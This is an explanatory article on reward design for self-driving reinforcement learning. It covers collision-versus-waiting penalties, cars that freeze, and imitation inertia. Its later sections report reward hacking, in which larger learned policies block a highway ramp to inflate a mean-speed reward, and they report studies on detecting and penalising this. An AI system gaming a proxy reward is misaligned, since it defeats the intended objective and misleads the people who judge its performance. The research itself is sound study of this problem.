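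return if parked = p × return if successful + (1 − p) × return if crashed

The reward that Isele and others published in 2018 for turning at a junction is simple enough to work through by hand. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 on arrival. Knox and colleagues assumed a path of six lane widths, or about 20 m, a successful turn lasting 4 seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds.

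A successful turn takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway, after 10 steps, returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that waits out the time limit loses 0.01 a hundred times and returns −1. The indifference point is therefore:

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Under this reward, trying to turn scores higher on average than waiting as long as fewer than 16.5% of attempts end in a crash. At 16.5%, where the two choices are equal, the car completes about five turns for every crash and drives about 0.11 km (five full paths and half of another).

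Knox and colleagues left out discounting. Most of the teams used it in training, but researchers generally do not consider it part of a task that has a natural end. Including it here, at 0.99 a step, lowers the acceptable crash rate only slightly, to about 13%. The time limit has a larger effect. Isele and others allowed 60 seconds when parked cars or buildings blocked the view. Waiting then returns −3, and if a successful turn still takes 4 seconds, the acceptable crash rate rises to 35%. The longer limit was presumably meant to give the car more time to be careful, but it raises the acceptable crash rate, which is one reason to publish details such as time limits.

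For comparison, Knox and colleagues used the rate of police-reported crashes per kilometre among US drivers aged 16 and 17, the highest of any age group. They multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. Even the strictest of the nine functions, for driving through a crowd, allowed a collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' rate.

The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor collisions that a simulator would count, and a kilometre of junctions or crowds is more dangerous than an average kilometre of road. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

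### Heavy penalties and cars that will not move

A factor of 2,000 implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km between crashes. For the junction reward to set the same standard, the car would have to complete about 100,000 turns per crash, which would mean raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

One objection is that a car trained with such a penalty would never learn to drive. Early in training, a policy might crash on one attempt in five. Under the original reward, its average return from attempting the turn is −1.38, already worse than the −1 for waiting. With a penalty of 180,000, the average is about −36,000. The algorithm would correctly find that this policy should stay put, so the car would get no practice.

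*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses only a small penalty for leaving the lane. The researchers warned that a car punished too heavily tends to wait until the episode runs out. They also subtracted 0.1 from the reward at every step to keep the car moving.

Knox and colleagues replied that the difficulty of learning should not determine how much a crash counts. The collision weight that gets a car moving without making it reckless depends on how well the car currently drives, so it would have to rise as the car improved. The true reward, however, describes the task, which does not change as the car improves. They suggested starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it in stages to its true value. The low penalty would then be temporary shaping, and the car would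 be optimising the true reward by the end of training.

This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues left testing it to future work. A penalty of 180,000 might also cause practical problems, because a single rare crash would outweigh every other reward in an update.

### Loopholes and tuning by trial and error

Searching for loopholes requires a trained policy. Knox and colleagues suggested taking a drive that contains a suspicious habit, changing it as little as possible to remove the habit, and computing the return for each version. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. A car that circles to collect a reward for distance would clearly fail this test. They found nothing so blatant in the driving literature. Their only example was the racing cars' tendency to stay in the middle of the track.

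The auditors thought the designers had probably caught the worst loopholes while tuning their rewards. Eight of the ten teams described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

This procedure can overfit, because the designer chooses weights that work with a particular algorithm, on particular roads, after a particular amount of training. Other researchers may then use the reward elsewhere, or the designer may train the final policy for longer, which can expose faults in the reward that the shorter runs did not. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm used for tuning.

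Trial and error may also explain the low collision penalties. If a heavy penalty leaves the car parked and a light one gets it moving, a designer who wants it to drive will choose the light one. The penalty then looks like a judgement about acceptable risk, even though the designer chose it only to make the car drive.

Knox and colleagues accepted trial and error in two cases. Designers can tune shaping rewards freely if they keep them separate from the true reward. They can also change the true reward when they learn something about what they want by watching the car, for example that passengers dislike late braking.

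The checks for missing and redundant terms require similar judgement. A reward for progress with no term for passenger comfort does not penalise harsh acceleration. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. The designer has to remove this overlap but keep both terms, because the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers wear from rough driving.

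### Half a trip and the price of a life

Progress is hard to define. Knox and colleagues considered measuring it as the share of the route completed at each step, which adds up to 1 over a full trip. They imagined two taxi services. One always stops halfway to the destination. The other cancels half of its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both average 0.5 progress per trip, but the researchers would much rather use the one that cancels.

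The 2017 CARLA reward gives the same amount for every metre, wherever it falls on the route, so it fails to separate the two services, which both average about 500 over a 1 km trip. Rewarding only arrival would separate them, with 0 for the first service and 0.5 for the second, but it would score a passenger dropped one corner from the destination the same as one abandoned miles away.

Knox and colleagues suspected that a drop-off point is usually worth least when it is far from both the start and the destination. In that case, the value of stopping should fall at first as the car makes progress, and rise only later. The value also depends on the passenger's plans. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more by stopping short than someone going there for a snack, and the car does not normally know the reason for the trip. The researchers suggested that passengers could choose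 to tell the car if reaching their destination matters a great deal.

Combining progress with other outcomes again means combining different units. Even a single attribute can involve several units, as the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours in court and sometimes time in prison. Knox and colleagues proposed expressing everything in money. A drive's return would be the expected change in net profit, added up over everyone it affects, and the terms would need no separate weights. For outcomes without a market price, designers could estimate how much people would pay to obtain or avoid them.

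Governments already put a dollar value on the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020. This figure is meant for small changes in risk, so cutting a person's chance of dying by one in a million is worth $11.60. If a trip is worth $10 more to a passenger than staying at home, and death is the only harm considered, the trip is worth making only if its chance of killing someone is below about one in 1.16 million. That threshold is also an indifference point, but it is based on a published estimate rather than a number chosen to make training work.

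Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that optimised a reward of this kind. Using money would make the exchange rates explicit, but people would still argue about them. Willingness to pay rises with income, so a designer who used it to set the weights would value the comfort of rich passengers more than that of poor pedestrians. An operator that counted only its own profit would also leave out most of the harm to people outside the car. Even so, the proposal covers far more than the usual public measures, such as miles per disengagement, which combine distance with a count of one kind of unwanted event.

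### Practice since the audit

Later reviews show little sign of improvement. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating driving rewards except the eight checks. They considered the checks hard to apply by hand, because nobody can search a realistic driving task for every behaviour a reward might accidentally encourage. They suggested generating dangerous scenarios automatically. Their criticism applies more to the search for loopholes than to the crash comparison, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

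Nine of the publications in their review left comfort out of the reward, and none adjusted its reward to the driving context. But at least seven of the reviewed publications were also in the 2021 sample, and many others were just as old, so we can't tell much from the review about whether researchers changed their habits afterwards.

The 2025 survey by Delavari and colleagues, which covers newer work, lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score (a benchmark metric) as the most common ways to evaluate a policy trained in CARLA. Return is not on the list. Comparing these metrics with the return would help show whether a policy is bad because training failed to optimise the reward or because the reward itself was bad.

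Research on reward design has continued. In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues published a study linking trial-and-error reward design to overfitting and invalid task specifications. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) both cite that study. Citations in this specialist literature are not evidence that people who train driving policies have changed what they do.

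Individual formulas give a more direct but less systematic picture. The roundabout reward in the audit, by Chen and others, subtracted 10 for a collision, which about two steps of good driving could offset. A year later, *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020) raised the penalty to 200. The new reward gives 7.9 per step at 8 m/s, so a car offsets the penalty in about 25 steps, or 20 m of driving if each step lasts a tenth of a second. A car that crashed halfway through a 1 km trip would have a return of about 4,700, while a parked car's return would be negative.

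The 2022 reward that subtracts 0.1 per step to keep the car moving is modelled on this formula. It adds a penalty for following too closely but keeps the collision weight at 200, so it also fails the crash comparison. *GIN* (2022) puts collisions in a separate cost function instead of the reward, which avoids directly setting how much progress offsets a crash. The six weights in its reward are "experimentally obtained", which suggests trial and error.

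The reward function NVIDIA published as a starting point for training has the same weakness as the older formulas. If we ignore its minor terms, a car that gains more than ten units of progress before crashing gets a higher return than one that stays parked.

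## Penalties for waiting behind a blocked lane

The audit's crash comparison concerned a car deciding whether to set out, but a car already on the road can face a similar choice. Suppose a van has broken down in a single-lane street and the car behind it cannot get past. A human driver would wait for as long as the van stayed there. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, use a scene like this to explain why a car trained by reinforcement learning might drive into the obstacle instead. As in the highway-env example, a penalty that builds up during a long wait can exceed the penalty for a collision.

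### The break-even time

Let C be the collision penalty and w the penalty for each second of waiting. Assume that a collision ends the episode, so a car that crashes stops losing points for waiting. If the lane stays blocked, waiting T seconds returns −wT, while crashing at once returns −C. Crashing therefore scores higher once T exceeds the break-even time:

T* = C / w

The roundabout reward that Chen and others published in 2019 subtracts 0.1 at every 100 ms step, or 1 per second, and subtracts 10 for a collision. Ten seconds of waiting therefore reduces the total reward as much as a collision does. An episode lasts up to 50 seconds, so a car that waits until the end loses 50, as much as five collisions. The table compares this reward with two others that Knox and colleagues documented in their audit.

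| Task | Waiting penalty per second | Collision penalty | Break-even time | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 1 | 10 | 10 s | 50 s |
| Turn at a junction | 0.05 | 10 | 200 s | 20 s or 60 s |
| Driving through a crowd | 1 | at least 500 | at least 500 s | 120 s |

Of the three tasks, only the roundabout has episodes longer than its break-even time, the point at which the total penalty for waiting equals the penalty for a crash.

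The formula leaves out the points the car could earn after the van moves. If the rest of the drive is worth F points, the break-even time rises to (C + F) / w. Chen and others also reward speed, and at up to 5 m/s their speed term gives 10 points per metre. Driving the second half of a 125 m route at 5 m/s earns about 612 points after the time penalty, so the break-even time becomes 622 seconds, far longer than the episode. Crashing therefore scores higher on average only if the van is unlikely to move. For example, if 50 seconds remain and the van will either leave after 20 seconds or stay for good, the chance of it leaving must be below about 6%.

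The ten-second figure also assumes that the car is already right behind the van. A car that stopped 5 m short could earn about 50 points by driving into the van, and would lose only 10 for hitting it. It could earn nearly as much without crashing by creeping up to the van's bumper and stopping, but a policy that is still learning might learn to crash first.

The car can end the episode with an even smaller penalty by straying more than 2 m from the route. It then loses only 1 point, the same as for one second of waiting. If there is room beside the van, the car can avoid further waiting penalties by driving onto the pavement.

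### Discounting and time limits

Discounting makes a long wait cheaper. Chen and others let the policy choose an action every 400 ms and used a discount factor of 0.99 per choice. Each choice to wait costs 0.4, so n of them in a row cost

0.4 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / (1 − 0.99) = 40 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The total waiting penalty reaches 10 after about 29 choices, which moves the break-even time from 10 seconds to about 11.4. Waiting for the whole episode brings a penalty of 28.6 instead of 50, and waiting forever would bring a penalty of 40. Any collision penalty above 40 would therefore make crashing worse than waiting, however long the lane stayed blocked.

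A more short-sighted car would behave better here. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total discounted penalty for waiting forever would be only 8, less than the penalty for the crash. Designers usually raise the discount factor to give distant consequences more weight, but in this scene the distant consequence is a growing waiting penalty.

A time limit also caps the total penalty for waiting. A car that reaches the van with 8 seconds left loses at most 8 by waiting, so it should wait, while a car that arrives with 40 seconds left should crash, even if both have exactly the same view of the street.

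How the time limit affects learning depends on the training program. The program can treat the limit as the true end of the drive, with no penalties after it, or as the point where the simulation happened to stop, adding a forecast of the return that would have followed. Knox and colleagues suspect that most teams did the latter. The forecast then includes the penalties for waiting beyond the limit, so a shorter episode does not make the total penalty for waiting look smaller. When updating its forecasts, the crowd-driving team discarded drives that ran out of time, which made the forecasts somewhat optimistic.

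Another reward in the audit subtracts 50 for a collision and 50 for reaching the time limit. A car still stuck behind the van at that point receives the same final penalty as a car that hit it.

### Penalising risk before a collision

Abouelazm and colleagues argue that adjusting the weights does not fully solve the problem, because a collision penalty says nothing about the dangerous moments before impact. They add a penalty that rises as the car gets close to another vehicle or an obstacle:

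risk = [((|dₓ| − cₓ) / rₓ)^Pₓ + ((|d_y| − c_y) / r_y)^P_y + 1]^(−P)

dₓ and d_y are the distances between the two centres along and across the road. cₓ and c_y are the distances at which the two would touch, and rₓ and r_y are the clearances the designers want. The exponents Pₓ, P_y and P control how quickly the penalty falls. P is always 4, and for a static obstacle Pₓ is 2 and P_y is 4.

The formula needs a correction when an obstacle is straight ahead. The sideways clearance is then negative, and its fourth power is a large positive number, which almost removes the penalty. The researchers presumably count negative clearances as zero. With that change and a desired clearance of 2 m, the risk is 1 on contact, 0.41 at a gap of 1 m and 0.06 at 2 m.

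The reward subtracts half of this value and half of a second one, whose desired clearance depends on speed. For an obstacle ahead, that clearance is the distance the car would need to stop if it accelerated briefly and then braked gently. With the published settings, it is 0.7 m for a stationary car and 9.7 m for one travelling at 6 m/s. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second value is calculated from the time to collision instead. If several vehicles are nearby, only the riskiest counts.

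The penalty for a collision is 25 at very low speed and 50 at the maximum of 6 m/s, and there is no penalty for running out of time. The reward still penalises waiting because it includes a term for driving at 4 m/s. A stationary car loses 0.125 per step through that term, and about 0.03 more for risk if it stands 2 m behind the van. After 160 steps there, it has lost as much as it would in a slow collision. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which most of the audited teams used, the total penalty for waiting forever would be only about 16, so the car should wait. Without discounting, the penalty for waiting would eventually exceed the penalty for a crash, even though the new reward was meant to prevent crashes.

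The researchers did not report a test with a blocked lane. They trained policies in CARLA at seven junctions without traffic lights and tested them at three others, with vehicle and obstacle densities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The two baselines were reduced versions of their own reward, one with terms for traffic rules and progress, and the other with driving style and comfort added. Each cell below gives the results for the three densities in that order.

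| Reward | Reached the goal (%) | Collided (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | 34 / 27 / 21 | 43 / 56 / 62 | 23 / 18 / 17 |
| With style and comfort | 64 / 46 / 36 | 36 / 54 / 63 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| With risk as well | 73 / 61 / 48 | 20 / 31 / 39 | 7 / 9 / 13 |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that their reward cuts collisions by 21% on average. This figure matches the average drop in percentage points against the better baseline, so the relative reduction is about two-fifths. But the cars left the road much more often, which offset nearly half of the reduction in collisions. Even with the full reward, they crashed in a fifth of the easiest tests.

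Almost no car ran out of time, whichever reward it was trained with. If a test had included a lane that stayed blocked, a car that waited properly would have timed out. The results show that the risk term helps at junctions, but they don't show whether it teaches a car to wait behind a van blocking its lane.

### Cars that learn not to move

The simplest way to stop a car from crashing to escape a wait is to make the collision penalty larger than the total penalty for waiting out the episode. However, a heavy collision penalty can teach an unskilled car to stay parked, as the audit noted. A designer can, in principle, avoid both failures. Suppose arrival scores 100, waiting out the episode scores −50 and a collision scores −60. Crashing then scores worse than waiting, and trying to drive scores better on average than staying put unless about 94% or more of attempts end in a crash.

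A 94% crash rate is unacceptable, but enforcing a sensible one would take an enormous penalty, as with the junction reward. Removing the incentive to hit the van is therefore much easier than setting a sensible level of risk, which is the task likely to make a learning car freeze.

*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards based only on speed and collisions can lead a car to drive badly until it crashes, or make it too cautious. The paper's highway driving system adds a planner that restricts the car to actions it classifies as safe. The planner can relax its limits slightly when they would rule out every useful movement.

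A robot can also freeze without learning from a reward. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described robots that stop in dense crowds because their planners classify every path forward as unsafe. People make room for each other as they walk, and a planner that ignores this will miss paths that would open once the robot moved. Even with perfect predictions of where each person would walk in its absence, a robot might find no gap. Trautman and Krause therefore argued that the problem has little to do with uncertain predictions, although these do make a planner keep clear of a wide area around everyone. Trautman (2013) noted in his thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, that a feasible path typically exists when a robot freezes.

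The proposed solution was to predict the movements of the robot and the people jointly. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a model of cooperation between robots and people in 488 runs through real crowds, and concluded that robots need such a model to move safely and efficiently. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) makes the same argument and adds that most earlier navigation methods lacked one.

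A broken-down van cannot make room, so cooperation from other drivers helps only if the car has to pass through oncoming traffic. Raising the waiting penalty would be a poor remedy for a frozen planner, because it would make the car accept more risk without correcting its predictions. A planner can also stall when its predictions are accurate. In simulated mazes, *Stuck in Place* (2026) traced many stalls to the planning objective, because a plan's score did not improve even when the plan took the agent closer to its goal.

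Imitation learning can produce a car that stays stopped, even without a penalty for waiting or collisions. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) called this the inertia problem. In recordings of good driving, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later. During a 30-second red light recorded ten times a second, about 300 frames show a stopped car that should stay stopped, and only a few show it setting off. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can match almost all of these frames by learning not to accelerate when the speed is zero, so once the car stops, it may never start again.

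The researchers attributed a failed drive to inertia if the car stood still without touching the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. Such failures became more common as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100, since most of the extra recordings repeated the same pattern. The network needs speed as an input to judge when to brake or accelerate, so instead of removing it, they trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image. This encouraged the network to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space.

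With this change, success in an unfamiliar town and weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck. Codevilla and colleagues also trained two copies of the network with the same objective and data, changing only the random seed. One often ran into other vehicles, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger.

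Later researchers tried to separate the causes of a driver's actions from things that merely accompany them. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that simply speeding a car up to overcome inertia can cause collisions, and proposes a policy that uses only the inputs identified as causes. Researchers were still studying the problem in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023).

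*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) examines a related problem, in which a planner mostly extends the car's recent motion. The paper introduces a simulator and a test of causal understanding, both built from Waymo's public driving data, and combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning gives a stuck car an incentive to move, but someone then has to decide how heavily to penalize waiting.

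### Why the car is standing still

Stationary time includes waits at red lights as well as time when a car has frozen, so it cannot be used alone to tell them apart. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, measured the share of time that eight driving systems spent stationary on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult CARLA routes. They also compared driving scores, which combine the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. UniAD and VAD had the lowest scores and stood still for 46% and 48% of the time. PDM-Lite had the highest score, 96.6, and stood still for 20% of the time. SparseDriveV2 stood still for only 7% but scored 87.2. An engineer who chose the system with the least stationary time would therefore reject the highest-scoring system, presumably because some of PDM-Lite's stops were necessary.

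The benchmark's comfort metric had the opposite mistake. It divided each drive into one-second pieces and measured the share in which acceleration, turning and similar measures stayed within limits. A stationary car always passed, and coding errors made most moving cars fail. Across the eight systems, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with stationary time. Fixing the errors reduced the correlation to 0.66. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues divided the route by distance instead, it fell to 0.06, because a stationary car no longer added comfortable pieces.

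Dividing a penalty by distance works for comfort, which describes how a car moves, but not for waiting, when the car isn't moving. Designers have instead tried to make exceptions for justified stops. *Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning with Expert Demonstrations for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) lifts its penalty for being near other vehicles when the car slows down or waits in congestion. But it keeps a constant penalty of 0.1 per step, and the penalty for a collision is only 10, so waiting in a queue for more than 100 steps is still penalized more than crashing.

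The 2022 reward in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* penalises light braking close to the vehicle ahead, regardless of why the car has stopped. A car whose centre is within 8 m of the other vehicle's centre loses 10 per step unless it brakes at 0.7 or more. If it waits that close behind a stopped van with its brake only lightly applied, it loses 200 in 20 steps, the same as the penalty for a collision.

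One of the audited rewards goes further and exempts stops for both red lights and obstacles. Knox and colleagues report that the simulator sets a target speed based on the lights and obstacles ahead, and the car earns up to 1 per step for matching it. Standing still anywhere else ends the episode with a penalty of 1. If the target speed behind the van is zero, waiting earns the full reward and the car has no incentive to crash.

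The car also has no reason to leave, because waiting earns 1 per step, the same as perfect driving. It can stay behind the van forever without losing reward, even if a gap opens in the oncoming traffic. A car might do equally well by stopping behind a legally parked vehicle, if the simulator counts that as an obstacle. An exemption for queues therefore has to distinguish traffic that will move from vehicles that will not, which even human drivers often find hard in the first minute.

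Mistakes in recognising justified stops matter less if they are random than if they are systematic. If Chen and others had exempted blocked lanes, and the exemption had worked on nine steps out of ten, the average waiting penalty would have fallen to 0.1 per second. The break-even time would have risen from 10 seconds to 100, twice the length of an episode. But if the program never recognised a fallen tree as an obstruction, a car behind one would receive the full penalty at every step.

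Even a perfect exemption from the waiting penalty does not give a stuck car a way out. A human driver stuck behind a van eventually turns round or calls for help. A policy that controls only the steering, throttle and brake cannot call for help, and if it cannot reverse, it may not be able to turn round either. Robotaxis that block real streets, which a later section covers, need some such option. The designer has to set the penalty for using it low enough that the car will use it when stuck, but high enough that the car will not use it at every red light.

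## Average speed against journey time in merging traffic

A car may also stop on a clear road, with no collision penalty to avoid, because stopping raises the score for everyone else. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained cars to join a simulated highway with a reward for the average speed of all traffic. Under some of the resulting policies, cars stopped on the ramp and never joined.

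The researchers tested whether reward hacking gets worse as policies become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, trained policies on them, and scored the policies on the intended objectives. Four of the nine rewards concern traffic.

### The simulated merge

The experiment used Flow, a traffic simulator that extends SUMO. On one road network, cars from a ramp merge onto a highway. On another, one to four cars with learned driving policies and 10 to 20 cars that drive like humans pass through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one.

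The human-like cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of how people follow the car ahead. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, give its formula:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead, and s* the gap the driver wants at that speed. The constants a and δ set how briskly the car responds. Suppose a car travels at a steady speed with twice the gap its driver wants. The gap term is 0.25, so the speed term must be 0.75 for the acceleration to be zero. If another car merges ahead at the same speed and halves the gap, the gap term rises to 1 and the acceleration becomes −0.75a. The car brakes, which shortens the gap for the car behind, so the slowdown travels back along the highway.

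The policy controls only the acceleration of the learned cars. For each one, it observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly in front and behind. The researchers wanted the policy to keep the average commute short and to limit acceleration, because hard acceleration increases emissions. The flawed reward replaced commute time with the mean speed of the cars in the simulation.

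Cars controlled by policies with small neural networks merged onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Mean speed rose because the highway cars no longer had to brake, but the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

### Why stopping raises the mean

Suppose 20 cars are driving along a 2.7 km stretch of highway at 30 m/s, and a car on the ramp is about to join them and travel the same distance. If it merges, the braking lowers everyone's average speed to 27 m/s. If it stops, the highway cars stay at 30 m/s and the ramp car has a speed of zero, so the mean speed of all 21 cars is 600 / 21 = 28.6 m/s.

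| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed while the 20 cars pass | 27 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Each highway car's trip | 100 s | 90 s |
| Ramp car's trip | 100 s | never ends |
| Average trip, counted after 10 minutes | 100 s | 114 s |
| Average trip, counted after an hour | 100 s | 257 s |

A car stopped on the ramp can lower the mean speed by only a limited amount, however long it waits. If one of 21 cars stops and the rest travel at 30 m/s, the mean falls by 30 / 21 = 1.4 m/s, so stopping scores higher on mean speed whenever merging would slow everyone by more than that. Average commute time, however, rises with every extra second the car waits.

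The exploit works only if the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp. If three cars were stuck on the ramp, the mean speed would fall to 600 / 23 = 26.1 m/s, and merging would score higher. The exploit also requires steady ramp traffic, because blocking the ramp raises the score over a long period only if it keeps out later cars that would slow the highway again. If only one car ever needed to join, it would slow the highway once and the mean would then recover, whereas a stopped car would lower the mean at every step.

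Measuring commute time fixes the problem only if the measurement includes unfinished trips. SUMO's default trip records leave them out, so the average from those records would be 90 seconds when the ramp car stops and 100 when it merges, making stopping look better. A short test could mislead in the same way, because the average including the stuck car doesn't exceed 100 seconds until five minutes have passed.

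### Wrong weights, wrong quantity and wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards by how they depart from the intended objective. A reward with the wrong weights measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalising lane changes too lightly. A reward with the wrong quantity uses a different measure for the same idea, such as measuring congestion by mean speed instead of commute time. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right thing in too few places. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

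They call all three reward hacking when the trained policy does badly on the intended objective. This is broader than the usage so far, which has treated wrong weights as a separate fault. The paper summarises the four traffic rewards as follows:

| Flaw in the reward | Kind of error | Worse on the intended objective? | Sudden change as the network grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too lightly | Wrong weights | No | No |
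| Penalises lane changes too lightly | Wrong weights | Yes | Yes |
| Uses mean speed instead of commute time | Wrong quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |

As in the four-route example, a wrong weight does harm only if it changes which option scores highest. Underweighting acceleration may also be harmless at a merge because harsh braking delays the cars behind, so a reward for short commutes already discourages much of it.

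The paper's appendix makes this result less certain. It describes a set of trained policies that one of the researchers labelled acceptable or problematic according to their scores on the intended objective. Of the policies trained with wrong weights, seven of ten at the merge and nine of twelve at the bottleneck were labelled problematic. Unless the researchers used the lane-change reward on both road networks, some of these policies must come from the reward that underweights acceleration, which the summary lists as harmless.

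### Larger networks and sudden failures

Pan and colleagues varied the policy's capability by changing the width and depth of its neural network. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. Larger networks generally scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the intended objective. The intended score fell abruptly in four of the nine cases, three of them in traffic.

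An abrupt fall is hard to predict by testing smaller networks. An engineer who trains a series of small networks at the merge sees cars join the highway properly and mean speed improve with network size, but can't tell from those results that a somewhat larger network will block the ramp. A reward tuned by trial and error, like many in the audit, could therefore fail as soon as someone trains a larger network with it.

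The appendix gives the size of one acceptable policy for each task, which served as a trusted reference:

| Task | Trusted policy's hidden layers | Policies labelled | Problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong quantity | one layer of 4 units | 23 | 7 |
| Merge, wrong scope | two layers of 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Merge, wrong weights | two layers of 96 | 10 | 7 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | two layers of 64 | 12 | 9 |

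The trusted policy for the ramp experiment has only four hidden units, but trusted policies vary too much in size between tasks to suggest a generally safe size. Of the 23 policies trained on mean speed, 16 were acceptable, so the flawed reward did not always produce the bad behaviour.

In another traffic test, the researchers kept the network size fixed and varied the policy's capability by rounding its chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the score on the flawed reward roughly unchanged but lowered the score on the intended objective.

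Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect the bad policies without information about the intended objective. Every ten steps, the program compared the accelerations a policy might produce with those the trusted policy might produce in the same situation. The researchers measured how often it gave a problematic policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. At the bottleneck, the best versions of the program reached 89%. For the policies trained on mean speed, the two versions that averaged the differences over a drive reached only 53% and 55%, and one that used the range of the differences reached 71%. An engineer who can measure commute times does not need such a detector, because those times would immediately reveal the stuck car.

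### Staying close to a reference driver

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reproduced the blocked ramp and tested a way to prevent it. Their explanation follows the pattern of Goodhart's law. Among human-like drivers, higher mean speed is correlated with shorter commutes, but this correlation breaks down when training leads the policy into situations that such drivers almost never create, such as stopping on a ramp indefinitely.

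This explanation fits an apparently contrary result from the earlier study, in which Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between mean speed and the intended objective across 30 drives by their own policies. A designer who checked the reward only against recordings of human driving would have approved it, while checking it against drives by the policies in training would have given the designer a warning.

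Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference driver. It occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy scores worse on the intended objective than the reference does. Their remedy is to reward the policy for mean speed but penalise it for straying from the reference driver's behaviour. The penalty comes from this inequality:

gain on intended objective ≥ (1 / r) × [gain on proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

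Both gains are relative to the reference driver, in standard deviations of its rewards. Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the intended objective in the reference driver's own driving. χ² measures how differently the policy and the reference driver divide their time among situations and actions. Treating everything else as one situation, if the reference driver spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp, χ² is about 0.8 when the policy spends 10% of its time there and about 24 when it spends half.

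With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees an intended gain of at least (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25. If χ² rises to 4, the inequality guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 1.2.

Nobody can calculate χ² directly for a complicated simulation, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the policy's driving from the reference's. The more confidently this network attributes a moment of driving to the policy, the more the program subtracts from the reward for that moment. The reference was a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model. The policy started as a copy of the reference, but without the penalty it still ended up blocking the ramp.

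The table shows the median score on the intended objective over five training runs, in thousands. Scores closer to zero mean shorter commutes.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Reference driver | −2.28 |
| Trained on mean speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on mean speed, penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Trained on mean speed, penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the intended objective | −0.93 |

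Without the penalty, the score was about 25 times as bad as the reference driver's, though the ratio means little because a stuck car's commute keeps growing until the simulation ends. The best policy trained with the penalty halved the reference driver's score and came close to the policy trained on the right objective. Penalising only unusual actions is simpler to program and worked almost as well here, but it did not improve on the reference in the researchers' simulations of insulin dosing.

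These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by comparing scores on the intended objective. A designer who needs a proxy may be unable to do that, so the results at other strengths also matter. At a quarter of the best strength, the penalty for unusual situations and actions hardly helped, and the score was −54.35. At half the best strength, the median was good, but the spread was so wide that at least one of the five runs must still have failed badly. At five times the best strength, the score was −1.85, still better than the reference. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a strong penalty, even though too strong a penalty loses some of the possible improvement, because too weak a penalty can leave the ramp blocked.

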